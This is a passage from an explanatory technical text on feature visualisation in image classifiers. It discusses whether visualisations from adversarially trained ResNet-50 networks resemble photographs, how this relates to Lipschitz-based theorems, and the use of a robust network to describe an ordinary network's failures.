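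Geirhos and colleagues found another sign of improvement in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where visualisations and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation than in an ordinary network. For some units, a photograph produced slightly higher activation than the visualisation did. The visualisations still looked clearly different from photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues' tests on people gave similarly mixed results, with visualisations from such a network helping more than ordinary ones but less than photographs.

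The link to the theorems is only suggestive. Networks with a small Lipschitz constant tend to resist adversarial examples, and the theorems are more favourable to units with a small constant. But adversarial training covers only small changes. The network that Geirhos and colleagues used was trained against changes of up to 4 steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale, and two photographs generally differ by much more. Geirhos and colleagues ran the processing-path check on an ordinary InceptionV1, so it remains to be tested whether visualisations of adversarially trained networks would pass.

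The images may also come from a different network than the one being inspected. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to extract and visualise features, and notes that this is possible even when the inspected network had ordinary training. The features can help describe the photographs on which the ordinary network fails. They do not show what its own units respond to, because adversarial training produces different weights and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The ordinary network could rely on the fine patterns that adversarial training discourages, even if images from the adversarially trained network are clear.
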